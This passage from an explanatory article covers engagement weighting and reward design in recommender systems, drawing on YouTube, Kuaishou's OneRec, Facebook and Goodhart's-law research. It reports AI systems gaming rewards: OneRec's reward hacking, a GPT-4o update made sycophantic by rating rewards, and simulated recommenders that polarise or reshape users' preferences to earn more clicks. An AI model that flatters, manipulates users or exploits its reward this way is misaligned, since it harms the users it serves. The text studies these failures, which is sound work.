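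The gain in value is weak evidence about welfare, because the researchers calculated value from the same reactions they used for ranking. A puppy video may score higher on this measure than a flood report that readers were glad to have seen but answered with "sorry". The results on misinformation and website quality are more persuasive, since neither measure comes from reactions.

The test also re-ranked links that Facebook had already shown, so nobody used a feed with the new weights and no publisher could adapt to them. It applied the same ranking to every user. The predicted reactions came from data for the month being ranked, which a live system wouldn't have in advance.

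A platform could measure value-faithfulness better by asking users which items they valued and comparing their behaviour on those items with the rest. Even rough measurements would help, because a behaviour that is both less faithful and noisier than another should get less weight, so the company can skip any test that gives it more. Facebook did use such research for its weights, but according to a leaked document that Milli and colleagues quote, the base weights came from experiments measuring how much an interaction was worth to the person who posted the item. That can differ from the value to other readers, since a comment can please the poster without making the post any better for them.

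### When the north star is a poor proxy

Retention seems closer to user welfare than clicks are, since people tend to abandon services that keep disappointing them. Jeunen and colleagues say companies typically see it as a strong indicator of satisfaction. But people also return out of habit, because their friends are there or because a notification prompted them. Next-day retention counts someone who opens an app every morning and regrets it the same as someone who is glad they did. It also counts a person who leaves a job site because they have found a job as a failure.

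Daily measures also give frequent users more influence. Suppose new weights drive away 1,000 people who used an app once a week, and lead 300 others to use it every day instead of three days a week. The app loses about 143 visitors on an average day and gains about 171. Daily use rises, even though 1,000 people have left and the other 300 may not be happy about using the app more.

Other north-star metrics can fail in the same way. Microsoft found that worse results on its search engine, Bing, made people search more and raised advertising revenue. A metric that predicts revenue well can be a sensible choice for the company and still be a poor measure of whether the service is good for its users.

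## What a learning system does with a weighted reward

A weight can be used in training the models that predict behaviour, in the ranking score that combines their predictions, and in the reward of a system that learns by trial and error what to show. The same weight has a different effect in each.

### Loss weights, score weights and reward weights

Training a model to predict likes and replies means reducing the loss, a weighted sum of its errors on the two. Raising the loss weight for replies makes the reply predictions more accurate, possibly at the expense of the like predictions, but it doesn't make a reply count for more in the feed. If a viewer has a 4% chance of replying, the best prediction is 4% whatever the loss weight.

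The exception is a model that gives each item a single number and trains that number to fit several behaviours at once, as Kuaishou's replacement for its live-stream formula does. If a behaviour has probability *q* and loss weight *w*, the usual loss is smallest when

number = Σ *wq* ÷ Σ *w*

This is the ordinary weighted sum divided by a constant, so it ranks items in the same order. With loss weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, the puppy photo from the first example would get 0.30 ÷ 11 = 0.027 and the complaint about cyclists 0.45 ÷ 11 = 0.041.

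Changing the score weights reorders items immediately, and resetting them immediately restores the old order. The weights can only rearrange items according to the user's predicted reactions to each one.

Reward weights belong to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing items given what the system knows about the user. Training makes choices more likely when more reward follows them. The reward that counts can include later rewards, discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

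return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

Suppose a comedy clip earns a reward of 0.5 today and doesn't change the viewer's tastes, so similar clips earn 0.5 on each of the next two visits. A chess lesson earns only 0.2 today but gets the viewer interested in chess, so later lessons earn 0.8 each. A ranking by today's predicted reaction puts the clip first. Over the three visits, a policy earns more discounted reward by showing the lesson if the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

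The viewer may be glad of the new hobby, but the reward would be calculated the same way for a conspiracy video that made the viewer want more of them. The designer specifies only which outcomes earn reward, and the system can learn to recommend any sequence of items that produces them, so reward weights leave more room for unintended strategies than the other two kinds.

### One training cycle

Suppose a policy shows the puppy photo and the complaint equally often, with a reward of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. In 1,000 showings, the cycle runs as follows:

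1. The system shows each post 500 times.
2. It logs 100 likes and 5 replies for the photo, and 25 likes and 20 replies for the complaint.
3. It calculates the rewards, which are 150 for the photo and 225 for the complaint.
4. It updates the policy so that the complaint becomes more likely, say 60% instead of 50%.
5. In the next 1,000 showings it collects 600 observations of the complaint and only 400 of the photo.

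After more rounds, the system rarely shows the puppy photo. If people then start to like puppies more, the system has little data from which to detect the change. An ordinary prediction model also learns from what earlier rankings displayed, but here the reward directly determines what the system observes next.

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction*, describe a recommender of this kind in production at YouTube. It used REINFORCE, a method that changes the policy in proportion to

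return × gradient of log(probability of the item shown)

The gradient is the direction to adjust the model to make the item more likely. The method assumes that the policy being trained chose the items in the data. At YouTube, earlier versions of the recommender had chosen them, so Chen and colleagues weighted each example by the new policy's probability of showing the item divided by the old policy's probability. ShareChat's estimates use the same kind of ratio.

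*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of learning with and without this correction. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy showed the worst item most often and the best least often. The uncorrected learner ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its old frequency. By that rule, the best item gets 4.5% of showings, the same share as the worst, while the two middle items get 13.6% each. With the correction, the learner finds the best item. No correction can supply reactions to items the old system never showed.

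A second simulation covers pages that show several items. One item has a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. The standard correction puts nearly all the probability on the first item. Chen and colleagues' "top-K" version, set for two items, splits it roughly 60 to 40 between the best two. Recommenders still use these methods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), for example, applies REINFORCE to logs from another policy.

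### How a frequent signal drowns a rare one

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a Kuaishou system whose immediate reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like counts as much as one second of viewing.

Suppose a user watches six videos for 20 seconds each, and such a set brings 0.3 interactions on average. Viewing contributes 120 to the reward and interactions contribute 0.3. A policy that lost every like, follow, comment and share would still earn a higher reward if it added half a second of viewing per set. The interactions are also hard to learn from, because viewing time may easily vary by a minute between sets, which changes the reward by 60, while one extra like changes it by 1.

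A larger weight corrects the scale of a rare signal but not the shortage of data. Suppose one view in a thousand comes with a survey answer, and a designer multiplies each answer by 1,000 to compensate. If every answer is worth 1, the reward averages 1 per view. But it is 0 for 999 views in every thousand and 1,000 for the other, so its standard deviation is about 32. Each answer then shifts the policy strongly towards whatever one person happened to watch.

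*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google researchers added satisfaction to a REINFORCE recommender. Users answered about 2% of surveys, and only about one in thousands of engagement signals came with an answer. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the answer each user would have given about each item, then combined the predicted satisfaction with engagement in the reward.

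The surveys added information that behavioural data lacked. In more than two million interactions with survey answers, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often rated it quite differently. In live experiments, the new reward led the system to pick more items with high predicted satisfaction and fewer with low. Likes rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the reward didn't include them. These changes are better evidence that people were more satisfied than the predicted scores are, because a policy trained on those scores can also raise them by finding items that the prediction network overrates.

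### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

The main reward in Cai and colleagues' system is the time until the user next opens the app, which the policy tries to shorten. At each request, the policy sets eight weights between 0 and 4 for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The system then uses an ordinary weighted sum of those predictions to pick six videos. Reinforcement learning thus takes over tuning the score weights and can vary them by user and moment.

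Many things besides the videos affect when a user returns, so the engineers divided the actual return time by a predicted one. They also trained separate policies for frequent and occasional users, because frequent users come back soon anyway and would otherwise dominate the training. Because users could take hours or days to return, the engineers used the immediate reward, based on seconds watched and interactions, to guide learning in the meantime.

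The comparison group used a search method that companies commonly use to find ranking weights. The learned policy's advantage grew slowly for 80 days, then quickly until about day 100, when people were opening the app 0.45% more often. Daily users were up by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. A test of one or two weeks would have missed most of this gain.

The discount factor was 0.95 per visit, so a return 14 visits ahead still counted about half as much as the next one. This rewards the policy for building habits, whether or not users want them. The policy has only eight weights, which limits how precisely it could steer users.

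### OneRec

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the separate stages of retrieval and ranking with one model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains that each video has a code of three symbols, from coarse to fine, and the model recommends a video by generating its code. The model first learns to reproduce what the old recommender showed and then trains on rewards. For 1% of users, it generates 512 candidates, a reward model scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

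OneRec's reward has three parts. The first is a preference score, a single number from a model trained on clicks, likes, long views and other behaviours, with a loss weight for each. The second rewards the model for producing codes that match a real video, because more than half matched none after reinforcement learning. The third adjusts the reward for business reasons. Without filtering, OneRec showed many more clips from viral content farms, accounts that mostly recycle other people's videos. Whenever the share of these clips exceeded a limit, the team multiplied their preference score by a number below 1. This cut the clips' exposure by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

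The second part shows on a small scale how training can satisfy a reward without achieving the reward's purpose. When the engineers rewarded valid codes only among the model's five most likely outputs out of 128, those five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they checked five randomly chosen outputs instead, overall validity climbed to 95%.

The report also describes "slight reward hacking" in a test that used the predicted chance of viewing as the only reward. Training on the current model's outputs instead of an earlier version's raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou regards as statistically significant. Even a larger rise in time in the app would not have shown that the policy served people better.

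In related tests, OneRec reduced the number of videos people viewed by 4% to 16% compared with the old system. Views fell even without reinforcement learning, and by more when the model generated more candidates per request, so the reward does not explain the whole drop. Reinforcement learning deepened the fall from 4.18% to 9.87% with 32 candidates and from 12.75% to 15.06% with 128, but reduced it from 15.54% to 13.88% with 512. When the team used the broader preference score as the reward, views were slightly higher than without reinforcement learning.

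In the main test, OneRec alone roughly matched the old system on time in the app, but likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9%. Also using the reward model to choose among the generated videos raised time in the app by 0.54% and likes by 2.4%.

### Replacing the reward model with viewing time

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the reward model as susceptible to reward hacking, and the deployed version uses recorded user reactions instead. The system compares how long a person watched a video with their watch times for earlier videos of similar length. A 40-second watch scores 0.80 if the person watched 80% of those earlier videos for 40 seconds or less. Videos with scores in the top quarter get a reward of +1, those with explicit negative feedback such as a dislike get −1, and the rest get 0.

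The engineers compared the two rewards and a combination of them on the same new model. The table shows the changes in Kuaishou's main app relative to the first OneRec.

| Measure | Reward model | Viewing time and dislikes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

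The choice of reward barely affected time in the app but greatly affected how much people commented and shared. A company that looked only at time in the app, its most important metric, would have seen little difference between the rewards.

Rewards based on real feedback remove one cause of reward hacking, since a policy can't exploit a reward model's mistakes if there is no reward model. The OneRec-V2 report argues that such rewards avoid reward hacking, but someone who watches an infuriating video to the end without pressing "dislike" still produces a reward of +1, so the gap between viewing time and user welfare remains.

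The effect of the new reward also depended on the training data. When the reward was applied only to videos chosen by the older recommender, comments fell by 5.0% compared with the first OneRec. When the data included OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%. The feedback loop helped here because it gave the policy data on how people reacted to its own choices.

The reward may also have harmed new videos. In a test where OneRec-V2 handled every request in 1% of traffic, likes, comments and similar actions rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. A new video has few recorded reactions, and a system that seldom shows it won't collect more. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the test didn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the model's design.

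Later systems use rewards in more ways. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method deployed at Kuaishou that lets staff change reward weights while the system is running, so the changes take effect as quickly as changes to score weights. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that training a push-notification system on clicks alone led to clickbait, and adds a reward for what people do in the app afterwards. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) covers an advertising system that makes personalised videos as well as recommending them, so the reward can shape the content itself. The system mainly optimises for user feedback, subject to constraints on video quality and on how well a video matches the user's interests.

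### Changing users to make them easier to please

A recommender can earn more reward by finding items that suit a user, or by changing the user so that the available items suit them better. The studies that demonstrate the second strategy use only simulated users, which the researchers programmed to change in response to what they saw.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, note that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can also raise its score by making people more predictable or by driving away those who are hard to predict. An obvious safeguard is to set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. They tested this safeguard with a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. A learner that ignores the future should never cooperate, and simple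 learners almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperation became common, although each learner's own reward still didn't account for the future. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the selection step kept them.

In a toy news recommender, the same selection step made predictions accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but failed in the news recommender.

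This matters for systems such as OneRec, which rewards each video for users' reactions to that video and gives it no credit for their reactions the next day. Kuaishou still chooses between versions of OneRec partly by seven-day retention. If one version happened to make users more dependent on the app, it could do better in that comparison, though nobody has shown that this happens.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for whether a policy exploits its influence on users. The test compares the policy with one that the same training would produce if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in any situation, the first counts as exploiting its influence.

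Their simulation makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. If seven right-wing articles were enough to reach that limit (a number invented for illustration), showing those seven and then 23 left-wing articles would bring 7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks on average, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles.

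The learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leanings, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the rest showing articles the user had become more likely to click. It couldn't polarise centrist users, so it showed them what they liked. Training repeatedly produced this policy, even though it earned little more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked source.

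In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm a recommender might do by changing users' preferences. They evaluated the same recommendations against the preferences users had at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
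|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term reward with all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The policy trained on long-term engagement scored best by current preferences and worst by the other two measures. The policy in the last row, which maximised the sum of all three measures with equal weights, got about 30% less engagement but did far better on the other two. Even the policy that considered only the immediate reward shifted people's preferences, though less.

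Initial preferences are an imperfect standard, because the chess lesson would count against the system even if the viewer came to love chess. Carroll and colleagues call this measure crude, so they combine it with the others. They also designed the simulation so that a long-term policy would gain from shifting preferences, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much deployed recommenders shift them.

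Other researchers have treated a recommender's influence on users' interests as useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) simulates users whose interests change with what they consume and whose satisfaction depends entirely on quality. In this simulation, a policy that shifts users' interests towards better material makes them more satisfied. Real systems seldom have a measure of quality that could guide such shifts.

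### Chat assistants trained on user reactions

Chat assistants can go wrong in the same way when developers add user reactions to their rewards. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training an assistant partly on the predicted chance that a user would give a reply a "love" reaction. Such reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but optimising for them more aggressively led to reward hacking. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. For example, if the main reward subtracts 0.3 for a flattering answer and the ratings add 0.5 before weighting, flattery raises the total reward once the ratings' weight exceeds 0.6, even though the main reward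 is unchanged. A/B tests had suggested that users liked the new version, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to agree with people.

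## Why optimising a proxy harder can lower user welfare

Thumbs-up ratings and engagement are both some evidence of user welfare, so optimising them a little may help users. Over-optimisation means pushing such a proxy past the point where further increases in it lower user welfare.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

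Regressional failure comes from noise. A system that picks the items with the highest scores tends to pick items whose scores are too high by luck. If the highest of a thousand predictions gives a video a 12% chance of a like, the true chance is probably lower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because designers can mark down each score according to how unreliable it is. If values and errors both follow normal curves, the best estimate is

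expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise)

where scores and values are differences from the average. Let the variance of value be 1. A post that scores 3 with a noise variance of 2 has an expected value of 1.0. A post that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so it should rank first.

Extremal failure happens when a pattern that holds for ordinary items does not hold for extreme ones. People generally watch good videos for longer than bad ones, but the videos with the longest viewing times may be ones that people leave playing without watching.

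In causal failure, the designer mistakes a correlation for a cause. ShareChat risked this when it chose weights by their correlation with retention, because keen users may both comment more and come back more often.

Adversarial failure occurs when people exploit the proxy for their own goals. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, an author can ask which city has the worst drivers and collect replies from people who would rather have read something else. In Milli and colleagues' two-producer model, such manipulation cancels out only because both producers are equally good at it.

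### Why rare errors can matter more than common ones

Ordinary noise in a proxy reduces the gains from optimisation but doesn't make it harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if normally distributed noise is the only problem, expected value still rises with the score, but more slowly.

Other errors in the proxy are worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of over-optimising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large, which is known as the tail of the gap's distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

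An invented example shows the difference. A system scores some candidates and shows the highest-scoring one. The table gives the expected value of that item, in standard deviations above the average item. In the "noisy scores" column, every score contains noise as large as the real differences in value. In the other two columns, the scores are exactly right, except that one item in 10,000 is a trick that scores 10, far above any correctly scored item. The trick's true value is 0, the same as an average item, in one column and −1 in the other.

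| Candidates | Noisy scores | Rare tricks worth 0 | Rare tricks worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

With up to 1,000 candidates, the score with rare tricks is a better guide to value than the noisy score. With 100,000, an item that uses a trick almost always ranks first. Across all items, the score with rare tricks still has a correlation of more than 0.99 with value, compared with 0.71 for the noisy score. A company that tested both scores against a sample of survey answers would therefore choose the one with rare tricks, which fails when the company searches through more candidates.

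### What happens to things the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about, even without any noise or tricks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. It assumes that people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but that limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer's proxy rewards only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing the proxy until it reaches its maximum.

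Suppose a user has ten units of attention, which a feed splits between entertainment, *e*, and information, *i*. The user's welfare is √e + √i, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The feed's proxy for welfare is √e alone.

| Entertainment | Information | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

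The proxy rises throughout, while welfare rises until the split is even and then falls. A company that measured user welfare only after the first step would conclude that raising the proxy helps users.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If the feed still contained some information at that point, replacing a little of it with entertainment would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

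Reaching the floor isn't always a loss. A user who started with ten units of information and no entertainment would start and end with a welfare of 3.16. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level, however low. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the example, welfare can't fall below 3.16 because information can't fall below zero, but someone's health or a town's trust in its doctors can deteriorate much further.

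The paper applies the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. Optimising a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality can raise the total to 20, when all four equal 5. If further optimisation pushes diversity and well-being down to 0, the total drops to 14.1. In the paper's own calculations, welfare eventually fell below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

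The theorem concerns attributes that the proxy ignores completely, and a badly chosen weight can do much less damage. If the feed in the small example maximised √e + 0.5√i, it would stop at eight units of entertainment and two of information. Welfare would be 5% below the best possible, compared with 29% below when the proxy ignores information. The smaller loss depends on the square roots, because a plain weighted sum, e + 0.5i, trades the two attributes at a fixed rate, and the feed would still give all ten units to entertainment.

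One of the paper's remedies is to stop the system from changing anything that the proxy omits. In the small example, this would be safe but useless, because the system can increase entertainment only by reducing information. The remedy helps when the proxy covers several attributes that the system can trade against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

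They also propose changing the proxy regularly. People ask for more of whatever currently adds the most welfare for the resources it uses, let the system run briefly, and then reassess. With two units of entertainment and eight of information, a little more entertainment adds twice as much welfare as a little more information, so √e is a good proxy for now. Once the split is even, people should replace that proxy or stop optimising. This method is guaranteed to help only if the system changes things slowly compared with how often people review it, and uses all the resources it takes from attributes the proxy omits. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best outcome. At each review, people let the system trade off the attribute that adds the most welfare against the one that adds the least, while it holds everything else fixed.

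The remedy requires reviewers to know what adds most to welfare, and companies use proxies because they don't know this. It does make the reviewers' task easier, though, because they only need to judge which direction of change would improve on the current state, without writing down everything people value.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

Engagement can mislead even a company that wants only to please its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, without knowing whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

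In their model, a visit has two phases. At first the user wants to see more. After each item there is a probability *q* that they still do, so they want 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items on average. Once they have had enough, impulse can keep them scrolling. With probability *p*, an item is tempting enough to make them go on to the next one, which adds *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) unwanted items on average. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. A wanted item has an average value of *v*, and every item costs the user *W*, the value of what they could have been doing instead. This gives

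welfare per visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The user wants five items and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 if the user came | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

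As content becomes more moreish, sessions grow from 5 items to 14 while welfare falls by 90%. The company sees engagement rise steadily, then drop to zero when the user realises that visits are no longer worthwhile and quits.

The company can't detect a fall in welfare from session length alone. If the company raised *q* to 0.9 by finding content that people wanted for longer, with no moreishness, the average session would last 10 items and give the user a welfare of 20. With the original *q* and a moreishness of about 0.83, the average session would also last 10 items, but the user's welfare would be only 5.

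Some moreishness can raise welfare, since tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises from 3 to 3 + *p* as content becomes more moreish, welfare peaks at 11.5 when *p* is about 0.55. Raising *p* further lengthens sessions but lowers welfare.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it either tempts them more strongly to overindulge or holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. For example, a repair channel that spreads a two-minute fix over six videos holds viewers' interest for longer and gives them less value per video, without tempting them to overindulge.

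Welfare in the model depends only on the user's considered preferences, so an evening of idle scrolling counts as a loss even if the user later doesn't mind. The model also assumes that people know how much time they will waste on an average visit. People who underestimate this would keep coming back after their visits had become a net loss.

### When creators respond to the ranking

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the supply of content as given. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let creators choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as misleading headlines. Both raise engagement, but quality benefits users while tricks harm them. Tricks also take less effort to produce the same engagement.

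In a simple case, each user's welfare from an item is quality − tricks + 1, and users ignore any item that would give them less than 0. Engagement is quality + tricks, and tricks take creators no effort. If the platform ranks items by engagement, a creator competing for the top place adds tricks until users are only just willing to look. An item with no quality gets 1 unit of tricks, an item with a quality of 0.5 gets 1.5 units, and both leave the user with 0. If the platform chose items at random instead, creators would gain nothing by adding quality or tricks, so they would add neither and each user would get 1.

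More generally, if all users are alike and effortless content has some value to them, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations. If effortless content has no value to them, neither method benefits them. When users differ in how much they mind tricks, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random recommendations.

Tricks put users off, so creators who use more of them have to add quality to compensate. The model therefore predicts that good articles will also have clickbait headlines. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, treating angry language as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. The two had a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is weak support because likes are a form of engagement, and angry tweets may simply attract more of them.

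Making tricks require more effort can also lower the quality of what people see, because it diverts creators' effort from quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula could raise quality, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. If so, X's release of its weights might improve posts. But in the simple case above, added tricks cancel out any added quality, so users still end up with 0.

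Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If users fall into many groups with very different tolerance for tricks, each creator targets one group. Each can then win only a small share of the audience, and so invests little in quality. This doesn't happen when all users are alike. A platform can't observe quality directly, but the result suggests that even a company interested only in engagement might gain from paying for rough measurements of quality.

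### Over-optimising a learned reward

Experiments on language models have measured how far a system can optimise a learned proxy before the true goal suffers. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large "gold" model instead of paying people to judge answers. They treated its preferences between pairs of answers as the truth and trained smaller reward models to predict them. As they optimised answers against the smaller models, the gold model's scores rose at first and later fell.

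When the system generated *n* answers and picked the one its reward model scored highest, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised choices have moved from the original ones. α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, picking the best of 16 answers gains 0.99, the best of 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains 1.16. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary noise can't explain such a fall, so either the noise had an unusual distribution or other kinds of Goodhart failure were at work.

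Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping the optimisation early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences. This is a reason to doubt the OneRec-V2 report's argument that a recommender avoids reward hacking by learning from recorded reactions.

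Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If *K* is the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons used in training, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by about 40%. For a recommender that learns from survey answers, even a huge increase in answers would justify only slightly harder optimisation.

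Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that returns diminish strongly. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences or with feeds.

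### When harder optimisation does little harm

Optimising engagement is safest when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if moreishness never exceeds 0.05, each item's value is within 0.05 of 3 and the user wants about five items, choosing the most engaging content lowers the user's welfare by less than 0.7 out of a possible 10 or so. A library of short language lessons might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lessons, gossip and quarrels would not.

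Weak optimisation is also fairly safe. In the example with rare tricks, choosing from 100 candidates did almost no harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about systems far more capable than today's recommenders. They give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but a highly capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Limiting the system's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. A feed is already considerably limited because it can choose only from existing posts, while a system that makes a new video for each viewer has many more options.

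A recommender system can optimise a proxy strongly even if its ranker compares only a few hundred posts. Retrieval has already searched millions, the company keeps the changes that win its A/B tests, and creators copy whatever did well last month. The company needs a separate measure of welfare to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after welfare has peaked and started to fall.

The risk of losing users also restrains a company, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model only when welfare per visit reaches zero. With the numbers above, a company that maximised session length would raise moreishness to about 0.91, and its users would see 15 items per visit and gain nothing. A rival app that offered a welfare of 6 per visit would protect users better, because they would leave the first app once moreishness passed 0.8. But a rival can't offer that much if everyone's friends are on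 the first app.

Real users also differ, so they would leave gradually instead of all at once. The company could treat the early departures as a warning, although short tests often don't detect small falls in retention.

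## What company records show about engagement targets

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for several years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, describes internal memos in which employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The employees never established why activity had fallen, but suspected that videos and other professional content were part of the cause. The memos are among the documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

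In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would give priority to posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and cited research that passive viewing was worse for them than interacting with others.

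In training videos and memos, staff also gave the fall in engagement as a reason. The two motives are compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

### How Facebook chose the points

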